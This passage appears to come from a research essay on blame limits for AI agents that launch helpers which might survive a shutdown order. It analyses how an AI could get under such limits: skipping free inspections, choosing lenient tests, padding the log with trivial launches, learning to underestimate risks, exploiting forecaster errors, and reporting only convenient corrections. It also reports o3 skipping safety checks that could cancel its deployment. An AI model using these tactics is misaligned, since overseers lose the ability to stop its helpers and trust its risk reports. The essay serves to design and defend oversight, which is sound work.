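A low enough probability of survival lets an AI skip the relay, so an AI that wants to finish quickly benefits from low probabilities. It can get them without lying by leaving evidence unexamined, learning in training to underestimate risks, or searching for plans whose risks somebody else's forecasts underestimate.

### Not looking

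Suppose one helper in twenty has a flaw. Without a relay, a flawed helper always survives a shutdown order and the others always stop, so the AI's credence that its helper will survive is 0.05. The blame difference is 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the launch is permitted.

The AI could inspect the helper first without using any time or resources. In 95% of cases it would find no flaw and could still skip the relay. In the other 5% it would find the flaw, its credence would rise to 1, and it would have to attach a relay. An AI that values only the time saved by skipping the relay prefers not to inspect, because it can then skip the relay every time instead of 95% of the time. Over a thousand launches without inspection, about 50 of its helpers survive a shutdown order, compared with an expected 0.5 if it had inspected them all.

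This seems to contradict a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, according to which free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. The proof relies on the fact that an agent that looks can always ignore what it finds and do what it would have done anyway. For options a and findings f:

max over a of E[U(a)] ≤ sum over f of P(f) × (max over a of E[U(a) given f])

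The theorem applies only if both sides cover the same options. In the helper example they don't, because finding the flaw removes the option of launching without a relay, and the AI can't ignore what it finds.

Whether the AI wants to look also depends on how much it minds a surviving helper. If m is that amount, in the same units as the time saved, inspecting changes the AI's expected utility by

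0.05 × (0.99m − saving)

This is positive if the AI minds survivors enough to attach a relay to a flawed helper voluntarily. Only an AI that would knowingly launch a flawed helper has a reason not to look, and the limit is meant to restrain such an AI.

### Do people and models avoid free information?

In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang ran an experiment in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 left another person with $1, while taking the $5 gave that person $5 too. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% took the $5. In a second version, a coin flip had decided whether the other person's two payments were swapped, and participants could click a button to find out. When the payments had not been swapped, only 37% took the $5, and all of them had clicked the button.

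Clicking takes a little effort, so Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment but made participants open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the payments. The share taking the $5 fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% chose not to know. Only 27 people made these choices, but Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, found a similar pattern when they combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. In their data, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone had it.

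Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report rates of ignorance from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and note that some of this ignorance may be inattention. But the people who avoid information can be those it would particularly affect. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, people who preferred to avoid free evidence about intensive farming were particularly responsive when they got it, although the effect vanished within two weeks.

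One common explanation is that people avoid information to protect their self-image, and an AI may not have one. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) has registered an experiment to test whether a language model avoids information in the same game. The AI in the helper example doesn't need a self-image to avoid information, though, because the limit itself makes it better off not knowing.

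The closest evidence on AI comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), in which four models could check safety records before deploying a system. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. When checking was free and had no further consequences, all four models always checked. Tafveez then told them that checking could create a duty to fix problems, which might delay or cancel the deployment. OpenAI's o3 checked in only 40% of these runs, although checking was still free. When there was a duty but no threat of cancellation, it checked in 86%.

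o3 often left free evidence unread when reading it could get its deployment cancelled, which is roughly the behavior a blame limit would encourage. The other models did this much less often. Under the threat of cancellation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the evidence in 90% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always did. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had been reluctant to check in them, so the rates don't show how common avoidance is. None of the models' explanations for skipping the check were classified as strategic ignorance. But the classification put any explanation that compared payoffs under expected value, so this is weak evidence about why o3 didn't look.

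### Choosing what to find

If the limit currently forbids an AI to launch a helper, the AI has a reason to inspect it, but not necessarily to inspect it carefully. Suppose 9.5% of helpers have the flaw. A full inspection would clear the other 90.5%, and none of those would survive a shutdown order. The AI could instead choose a weaker test that passes every good helper and some flawed ones, so that 6% of those that pass are flawed. This test would clear about 96.3% of helpers, and the limit would permit all of them to run without a relay. In a thousand tests, about 58 of the cleared helpers would survive a shutdown order.

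The AI's credence of 0.06 after each pass is correct. A consistent updater can't expect a test to lower its credence on average, but it can choose a test that usually brings the credence just inside the limit. Economists call this technique Bayesian persuasion and usually study cases where one person chooses the test and another acts on the result, whereas here the AI does both.

The AI can also create evidence. In the original example, the designer's prior and the log gave a survival probability of 23/140. Suppose the AI starts 244 trivial helpers that are sure to stop when told, and the designer's program counts them as ordinary launches. The probability falls to 23/384, or just under 0.06, and the AI may skip the relay on the helper it cares about. Under the uniform prior, 25 trivial helpers are enough. Neither standard protects against this unless somebody else decides which launches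 go into the log.

### Learning to underestimate

Training can lower an AI's credences without the AI choosing to lower them. Developers often train models by rewarding success at tasks, which strengthens whatever internal processes led to the reward. Suppose they reward fast completion and apply the blame limit to the AI's own credence. If the AI reads the log as supporting a credence of 0.02 rather than 0.095, it can skip the relay, finish slightly sooner and earn a higher reward, whether or not 0.02 is accurate.

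Even a tiny advantage adds up. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the optimistic reading by e raised to the power of its advantage in reward:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × e^(n × advantage)

If the AI initially reads the log optimistically 1% of the time and the advantage is 0.01, then after 1,000 rounds the odds of an optimistic reading have grown by a factor of about 22,000, and the AI reads the log that way more than 99% of the time. Real training is much noisier, but the pressure is in the same direction.

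Developers could correct this by penalising survivors as well. If 7.5% of helpers without relays survive, skipping the relay adds 0.065 survivors per launch, so a penalty above about 0.15 per survivor outweighs the 0.01 saved by skipping it. But developers can only penalise survivors they see. If a shutdown order comes in only one training run in fifty, the penalty has to be above about 7.7. A large enough penalty also teaches the AI directly to attach relays, which makes the limit less necessary.

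Training usually helps keep an AI's beliefs accurate, because an AI that is wrong about its files or tools will fail at its tasks. But training does little to correct beliefs about what happens after a shutdown order. The task has ended by then, so an AI can stay wrong about it indefinitely without losing reward.

If training lowers only the figure that the AI enters into the formula, developers who could measure its credence would see that the two differ. If the credence itself changes, developers will find no such difference, and the AI will also fail to prepare for a survivor.

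The evidence for this kind of pressure is indirect. When developers penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, some learned to cheat without writing about it. Training after the text-prediction stage has also made some models' probabilities less well calibrated. The first result shows that training can make a measurement stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Neither result shows a model lowering its credences to get under a limit, and testing for that would need a separate experiment.

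### Choosing among plans

A designer could avoid both problems by having a separate forecaster supply the probabilities. The AI can't retrain the forecaster, but it can choose which plans to submit.

Suppose the AI has 20 plans for a job, none of which uses a relay. In each, the true probability that a helper survives a shutdown order is 0.10. The forecaster is right on average, but its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of 20 such estimates is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the truth:

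0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.044

Subtracting the 0.01 for a launch with a relay gives a blame difference of 0.034, which is within the limit, but the true difference is 0.09.

The AI could select for low estimates unintentionally by discarding every plan that exceeds the limit and picking the fastest of the rest. A single plan has about a 9% chance of getting an estimate of 0.06 or less, but the chance that at least one of 20 plans does is about 85%. With 100 plans, it is nearly certain.

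This is a case of the optimizer's curse, a term that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are equally valuable, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the figure is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

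The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because a good estimate is then more likely to belong to a good option. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the average disappointment for three options falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a simulation error.) The example of 20 equally risky plans is therefore close to a worst case for random errors, but an AI that generates many small variations on one plan would be in nearly the same situation.

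Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the designer thinks true risks are normally distributed around 0.10 with standard deviation t, the corrected estimate is

0.10 + (estimate − 0.10) × t²/(t² + 0.03²)

If t is 0.03, an estimate of 0.044 is corrected to 0.072, and the limit forbids the launch. If t is 0.06, it is corrected to about 0.055, and the limit permits the launch. In the example all the plans are equally risky, so the right value of t is zero and every corrected estimate is 0.10. The designer therefore has to know roughly how much the plans differ in risk. Several readers who commented on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also worried about needing this knowledge, and one said it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

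A second forecaster can help without a prior. If its errors are independent of the first one's and the AI may submit only one plan to it, that plan passes about 9% of the time. If the AI can keep submitting plans until one passes both, its chance of success is about 15%, still far below 85%.

Both remedies are designed for random errors. They do little against an AI that already knows which helpers the forecaster underrates, especially if the second forecaster was trained on the same records.

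### Planning on one set of probabilities and obeying another

Suppose an AI knows its plan has a true risk of 0.10 but launches because the official estimate is 0.044. It believes only the 0.10, even though it acts on the official figure, which is part of a rule it has to follow. Similarly, a bank plans on its own economic forecast but has to hold enough capital to survive a hypothetical recession chosen by its regulator.

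This is coherent for a single choice. Problems arise over a sequence of choices, because an early choice can affect what the rule allows later. That is why the AI in the first example refused to inspect its helper, even though its planning and its limit used the same credence.

The designer could apply the limit once, to the AI's whole plan. The AI could then plan to inspect the helper and launch it without a relay whatever the inspection finds. Before the inspection, this plan has the same 0.05 probability of a survivor as launching without inspecting, so a limit that permits one permits the other. Inspecting no longer removes any options, and Good's theorem applies again. But the limit now allows the AI to launch a helper that it knows will survive. Applying the limit at every step would forbid that launch, but it would again give the AI a reason not to inspect.

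Using two sets of probabilities also means that the AI benefits from correcting only some of the official errors. It has a reason to point out the mistake when the official survival probability is 0.15 and its own credence is 0.02, but to keep quiet when the official figure is 0.02 and its credence is 0.30. Over time, only the overestimates get corrected, so the official figures become too low on average. An AI that cared about survivors as much as its designer does would report both kinds of error.

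### A duty to investigate

The designer could require the AI to inspect whenever the information is worth more than the effort of getting it. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of negligence, that a survivor causes 100 units of harm and a relay imposes a burden of 3.

| Option | Expected harm | Expected burden of relay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without relay, no inspection | 5 | 0 | 5 |
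| Launch with relay, no inspection | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Inspect, attach relay only if flawed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The best option without inspecting has a total of 4, so the information is worth 4 − 0.20, or 3.80. The AI would have to inspect if doing so took less than 3.80 units of effort.

The value the AI places on an inspection depends on how likely it thinks the flaw is, and it has a reason to keep that estimate low. If it thinks only one helper in a thousand has the flaw, it values the inspection at about 0.1 and can skip it if it takes any real effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's doctor, who was sure the drug was harmless, would have put almost no value on reading the warnings. The probabilities used to value an inspection therefore have to come from somewhere other than the AI's own beliefs, such as the designer's records.

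Models may also weigh these values poorly. In Tafveez's experiment, checking was worth 15 points when the stated chance of a problem was 10% and 105 points when it was 70%, assuming every problem would have caused a failure after launch. Yet this increase in the stated chance raised the rate of checking by at most 21 percentage points for any model, even though the models explained their choices almost entirely in terms of expected value. Effort had a much larger effect. In the follow-up test in which all four models always checked when checking was free, charging 60 points lowered the rate to between 18% and 72%.

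Making inspection the default is simpler than assigning it a value. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to avoid learning. An AI's designer can go further and have a separate program inspect every helper before it starts. But this covers only the inspections the designer thought of, and an AI may know of others.

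### Blame for the choice not to look

Another repair is to treat the decision not to inspect as an action that can deserve blame. Heitzig and Hiller do this in their "knowledge gain" example, a simplified version of the choice about greenhouse gases in the 1970s. Humanity must decide whether to heat the planet without knowing whether it faces dangerous warming or an ice age. On their worst-case measure, a wrong choice gets no blame if nobody could have found out which danger humanity faced, since either choice might have been disastrous. If humanity could have found out first and didn't, it gets a blame of 1, even if it guesses right.

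The helper example is different because the AI has a safe option without inspecting. Even in the worst case, a helper with a relay survives with probability only 0.01. On the same measure, the decision not to inspect therefore gets no blame, and all the blame falls on launching without a relay.

The ordinary blame difference can include inspection as an alternative. If an AI inspects and attaches a relay only to flawed helpers, the probability of a survivor is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Launching without an inspection or a relay then has a blame difference of 0.05 − 0.0005, or 0.0495, which is up from 0.04 but still just within the limit. The blame for not inspecting can never exceed the risk that inspecting would have removed, and here that risk was already within the limit. The designer would need a stricter limit, perhaps 0.01, for risks that a free inspection would remove. Like tracing,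 this works in advance only if the AI realises that it could inspect.

Heitzig and Hiller also propose a general condition that knowing less should never lower agents' responsibility, as assessed before they choose, because otherwise they might prefer not to find out. Of their four measures, only the one that takes an option's largest gap on any kind of machine satisfies this condition. Subtracting the lowest available score, which solved the problem of every option being over the limit, breaks it. In the earlier table of machines, launching without a relay scored 0.60 after that subtraction. If the AI ruled out the fault that makes relays keep helpers alive, the score would rise to 0.89, so an AI that minimizes its score would have a reason not to investigate the fault.

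### Penalties for bad forecasts

The developers could also penalise inaccurate credences during training. For each job, they test a copy of the helper, without a relay, on a spare machine and deduct points equal to w times the squared gap between the AI's forecast and the outcome (the Brier score). If they scored only real launches, relays would hide many of the results, and the AI could lose fewer points by favouring launches with predictable results.

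This gives the AI a reason to inspect. If it doesn't inspect, its best forecast in the first example is 0.05, and it loses 0.0475w points on average. If it does, it knows what will happen and loses nothing. A rule that penalized only poor calibration would not give it this reason, because a constant forecast of 0.05 is already calibrated.

The penalty is much weaker against small understatements. Suppose the AI's honest forecast is 0.075 and skipping the relay is worth 0.01 points. Forecasting 0.02 adds 0.003w to its expected loss, so a w above about 3.3 would deter it. But the AI only needs to lower its forecast to 0.06, which adds 0.000225w, so w would have to be above 44 to deter that.

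At that level, the AI would lose about 39 points for a single survivor, while it loses an average of 0.01 for the small understatement. Because of random variation, if 7.5% of the copies survive, the developers would need nearly 5,000 scored launches to tell with about 95% confidence that forecasts of 0.075 were doing better than forecasts of 0.06.

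## Can the standards be combined?

In the original helper example, the other two standards made up for the AI's credence being too low. But they can also miss a danger that the AI sees. Suppose the log now covers 400 launches without a relay and still shows only 3 survivors. The AI also has the source code of the helper it is about to start. Only the AI is skilled enough to work out from the code that this helper will almost certainly ignore a shutdown order unless a relay passes it on, so its credence in survival without a relay is 0.90.

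A reasonable agent starting from the uniform prior gets (3 + 1)/(400 + 2) = 4/402, or just under 0.010. The designer's prior gives (20 + 3)/(100 + 400) = 23/500, or 0.046.

| Standard | Survival probability without relay | Survival probability with relay | Blame difference | Launch without relay, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-credence | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.890 | ruled out |
| Reasonable-agent, uniform prior | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0 | permitted |
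| Designer-fixed, Beta(20, 80) | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.036 | permitted |

Only the own-credence standard rules out the launch, and in this case it is right. The AI and the reasonable agent both have the log and the code, so the gap between their credences comes from the AI's greater skill. With a minute and some ordinary programs, the reasonable agent can count survivors, but it can't trace what the code will do when a stop signal arrives.

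A court could close the gap by holding the AI to its superior skill, as Abrahamson held the truck driver to his. But before the launch, only the AI can report what it can tell using that skill, so a designer who adopted the court's standard would be asking for the AI's own credence.

### Taking the highest figure

The designer could instead compute the blame difference on all three standards and apply the limit to the highest:

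combined blame = max(own-credence figure, reasonable-agent figure, designer-fixed figure)

This gives 0.154 in the original example and 0.89 in the new one, so the limit rules out both launches. It also makes the AI's credence safer to use, because a high credence can add a warning but a low one can't cancel a warning from another standard.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, defend a similar rule by imagining a committee. All its members have theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. If their estimates of harm are averaged, the correct member can be outvoted, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes a similar approach to ambiguous safety rules, proposing a guardrail that can warn whenever harm is plausible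 under any reasonable interpretation of them.

The committee argument works only if at least one of the standards gives the right answer. If the AI hadn't read the helper's code, it would probably have relied on the log, and all three standards would have permitted the launch. So even when the standards are combined, an AI that wants to skip the relay still has a reason not to read the code.

### Subtract first, then take the maximum

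Bengio and colleagues compare the highest probability of harm with a threshold. A blame limit compares two options, so the designer has to decide whether to take the maximum before or after subtracting one option's probability from the other's. Taking it before brings back the problem that pessimism about one option cancels out pessimism about the other. Suppose again that the designer in the original example puts the probability of survival with a relay at 0.15.

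| Standard | Survival probability without relay | Survival probability with relay | Blame difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-credence | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reasonable-agent | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.085 |
| Designer-fixed, pessimistic about relays | 0.164 | 0.15 | 0.014 |

The highest blame difference is 0.085, which is too high to permit skipping the relay. If we instead take the highest probability in each column and then subtract, we get 0.164 − 0.15 = 0.014, which is low enough to permit skipping it.

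Taking the maximum probabilities across standards before subtracting can lower the result but never raise it. The standard with the highest probability without a relay has a probability with a relay that is at most the maximum across standards. Its own blame difference is therefore at least as large as the difference between the two maxima.

A designer who, to be safe, subtracts the lowest probability with a relay from the highest without one may be combining numbers from different standards, and the result can be a risk that no standard supports. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example of what goes wrong when we compare ranges separately. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails. The expected value of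 the first bet is between 1.12 and 2.80, and that of the second is between about 0.93 and 2.78. The ranges overlap, so we can't choose a bet by comparing them. But if p is the probability of heads, the first bet is worth 0.3 − 0.4p more than the second, which is positive for every p up to 0.70, so the first bet is always better.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also describes comparing differences as better founded, although it takes more computation when there are many options. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build such a comparison into a guardrail. A single predictor estimates the odds of harm if a system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise those odds too much.

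Even when the designer subtracts first, the highest-figure rule can rule out every option. On any single standard, the least risky option has a blame difference of 0, so at least one option is always within the limit, but this is no longer guaranteed when standards are combined. If the designer in the last table put survival with a relay at 0.25, attaching the relay would have a blame difference of 0.086 on the designer's figures, and skipping it would still have one of 0.085 on the reasonable agent's, both above the limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same problem in programs that block any action above a fixed level of risk, and recommends falling back on the safest action available. Here the safest action depends on which standard is used, so the designer would have to name a fallback in advance.

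### The cost in false alarms

The highest-figure rule forbids an action if any of the standards does, so it inherits all their false alarms. Suppose each of the three standards wrongly forbids a harmless action 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three permit the action with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so the rule forbids it about 27% of the time. With ten such standards, the rule would forbid about 65% of harmless actions.

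Medical testing has the same problem. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou analyse protocols that diagnose a disease if any one of several tests is positive (*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, 2025). If the tests err independently, the share of healthy people the protocol clears is the product of the shares each test clears on its own.

Errors are rarely independent. The combined false alarm rate would stay at 10% if the three standards always raised false alarms on the same actions, and would reach 30% if no two ever did. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that positive correlation between tests reduces the combined number of false alarms among healthy people, but also means that the tests tend to miss the same sick people, so adding a test helps less.

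A simple model shows both effects. Suppose each of the three standards catches 80% of dangerous launches. In a share c of cases they all give the same verdict, and in the rest they err independently, so the correlation between any two of them is c.

| Correlation between standards | Harmless launches forbidden | Dangerous launches caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% |

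At a correlation of 1, three standards give the designer no more information than one. The reasonable-agent and designer-fixed figures already share a source of error because both rely on the log. If someone recorded survivors as having stopped, both figures would be too low.

Using similar language models to supply the figures would add to the overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events that had already been decided. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from chance in how the events turned out, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that sensibly gave every toss of a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*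 (2025) gives better evidence of shared mistakes, because it looks at questions that two models both got wrong. The two models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often, so better models may be less independent judges.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the AI has to do instead. In a thousand launches, 270 false alarms matter little if the AI only has to attach an unnecessary relay each time, but they matter more if it has to abandon 270 harmless jobs. The designer could bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 10% by loosening each standard until it raised false alarms only 3.5% of the time, but each standard would then miss more dangerous launches.

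Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game with ten actions, where too large a reward makes the game explode. Their guardrail used the highest estimate from any theory it counted as plausible. When it counted many theories, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When it counted only the likeliest, it rarely rejected anything and the game often exploded. They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

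### Three alternatives

A designer who finds the highest-figure rule too cautious could average the three figures, ask a person when the standards disagree, or use different standards for different purposes. In the table, the last option applies the limit to the reasonable agent's figure and uses the AI's own beliefs only to judge its intent.

| Rule | Original example | Second helper | What somebody has to measure |
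|---|---|---|---|
| Highest figure | 0.154, ruled out | 0.890, ruled out | The AI's credence, if the other standards permit the launch |
| Average | 0.083, ruled out | 0.309, ruled out | All three figures |
| Referral on disagreement | operator decides | operator decides | Each standard's verdict, and how well the operator judges |
| Different purposes | 0.085, ruled out | 0, permitted unless the AI intends survival | The evidence, and what the AI believes and wants |

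The highest-figure rule depends less on measuring the AI's credence accurately than the own-credence standard does. In the original example, the other figures already rule out the launch, so the AI's credence makes no difference. In the second case, the AI's credence decides the outcome, but the developers only have to distinguish 0.90 from a figure below 0.06, which is much easier than telling 0.02 from 0.07. An AI that hid what it had seen in the code could still defeat the rule.

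**Averaging** the three figures gives the right verdict in both cases. If their errors are independent and similar in size, the average also has a typical error about 42% smaller than that of a single figure. An error of 0.05 in measuring the AI's credence moves the average by 0.017.

Averaging also dilutes a high figure that appears under only one standard. In the second case, the average rules out the launch only because the AI's credence is so high. If that credence were 0.12, the AI's own blame difference would be 0.11, more than twice the limit. The average would be about 0.049, which would allow the launch, while the highest-figure rule would stop it.

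Pooling can lose a correct answer even when one member of the group has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A vote is cruder than an average because it ignores how confident each model is. But in the second helper's case, too, the one with the correct answer is outnumbered.

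**Referral** would send both launches to the operator. If each standard independently raised false alarms on 10% of harmless launches, the standards would also disagree about 27% of them, so an operator overseeing a thousand harmless launches would get about 270 questions. *CorrectGuard* (2026) illustrates how heavy such a load can be. It estimates the probability that an AI safety filter's decision is right, so that people can review the doubtful ones. If developers accepted a 10% error rate among unreviewed decisions, only about 36% of the decisions made by one filter, Qwen3Guard, could skip review.

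The operator also needs to see what the AI saw. If the request showed only the log, with 3 survivors in 400 launches, she would probably approve the second launch. If it also pointed to the lines of code that ignore the stop signal, she could check them without having to find them herself. She would never hear about a dangerous launch that all three standards permitted.

Another way to refer decisions is to set a threshold on a single risk score. *CORA* (2026), a safety method for AI agents that operate phones, scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and lets the agent carry it out only if the score is below a calibrated threshold. The threshold controls the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. Rejecting every action would reduce that share to zero, so a designer would also have to track how many harmless actions the agent rejected. Calibration also requires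 examples of harm, and a log with 3 survivors in 400 launches contains few.

The AI needs something safe to do while it waits for a reply. Bengio and colleagues note that they assume in their guardrail design that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. In the helper example, the AI can attach a relay and carry on, so it has little reason to ask.

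**Using different standards for different purposes** has a basis in the formal work on blame. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2004 that an agent's actual beliefs matter for intent. Halpern adds that the beliefs it should have had may be more appropriate for liability. Under these standards, the doctor who never read the drug warnings could be liable for his patient's death without having intended it.

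Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intent using the agent's own probabilities and preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. In their example, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, and Louis plants a bomb where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Sibella, but not if it couldn't affect Rufus, so he intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

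The second helper's survival, like Sibella's death, is foreseen but not intended. An AI that skips the relay to save time is 90% sure that the helper will survive, but it would skip the relay even if doing so had no effect on survival. The reasonable agent's blame difference is 0, so the liability test doesn't stop the launch either. To stop it, the designer would have to limit the risks that the AI knowingly takes, which is the own-credence standard again.

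A test of intent can still detect a problem that doesn't show up in any of the blame figures. Suppose an AI wants its helper to outlive the shutdown order, and leaves off the relay because that raises the probability of survival from 0.01 to 0.02. The increase is well within the limit, but the AI intends the outcome that the limit is meant to prevent.

Testing for this requires finding out what the AI wants as well as what it believes. Developers could make the relay save time instead of adding it, and see whether the AI still leaves it off. An AI that only wanted to finish quickly would attach it, but an AI that wanted its helper to survive might also attach it if it suspected a test.
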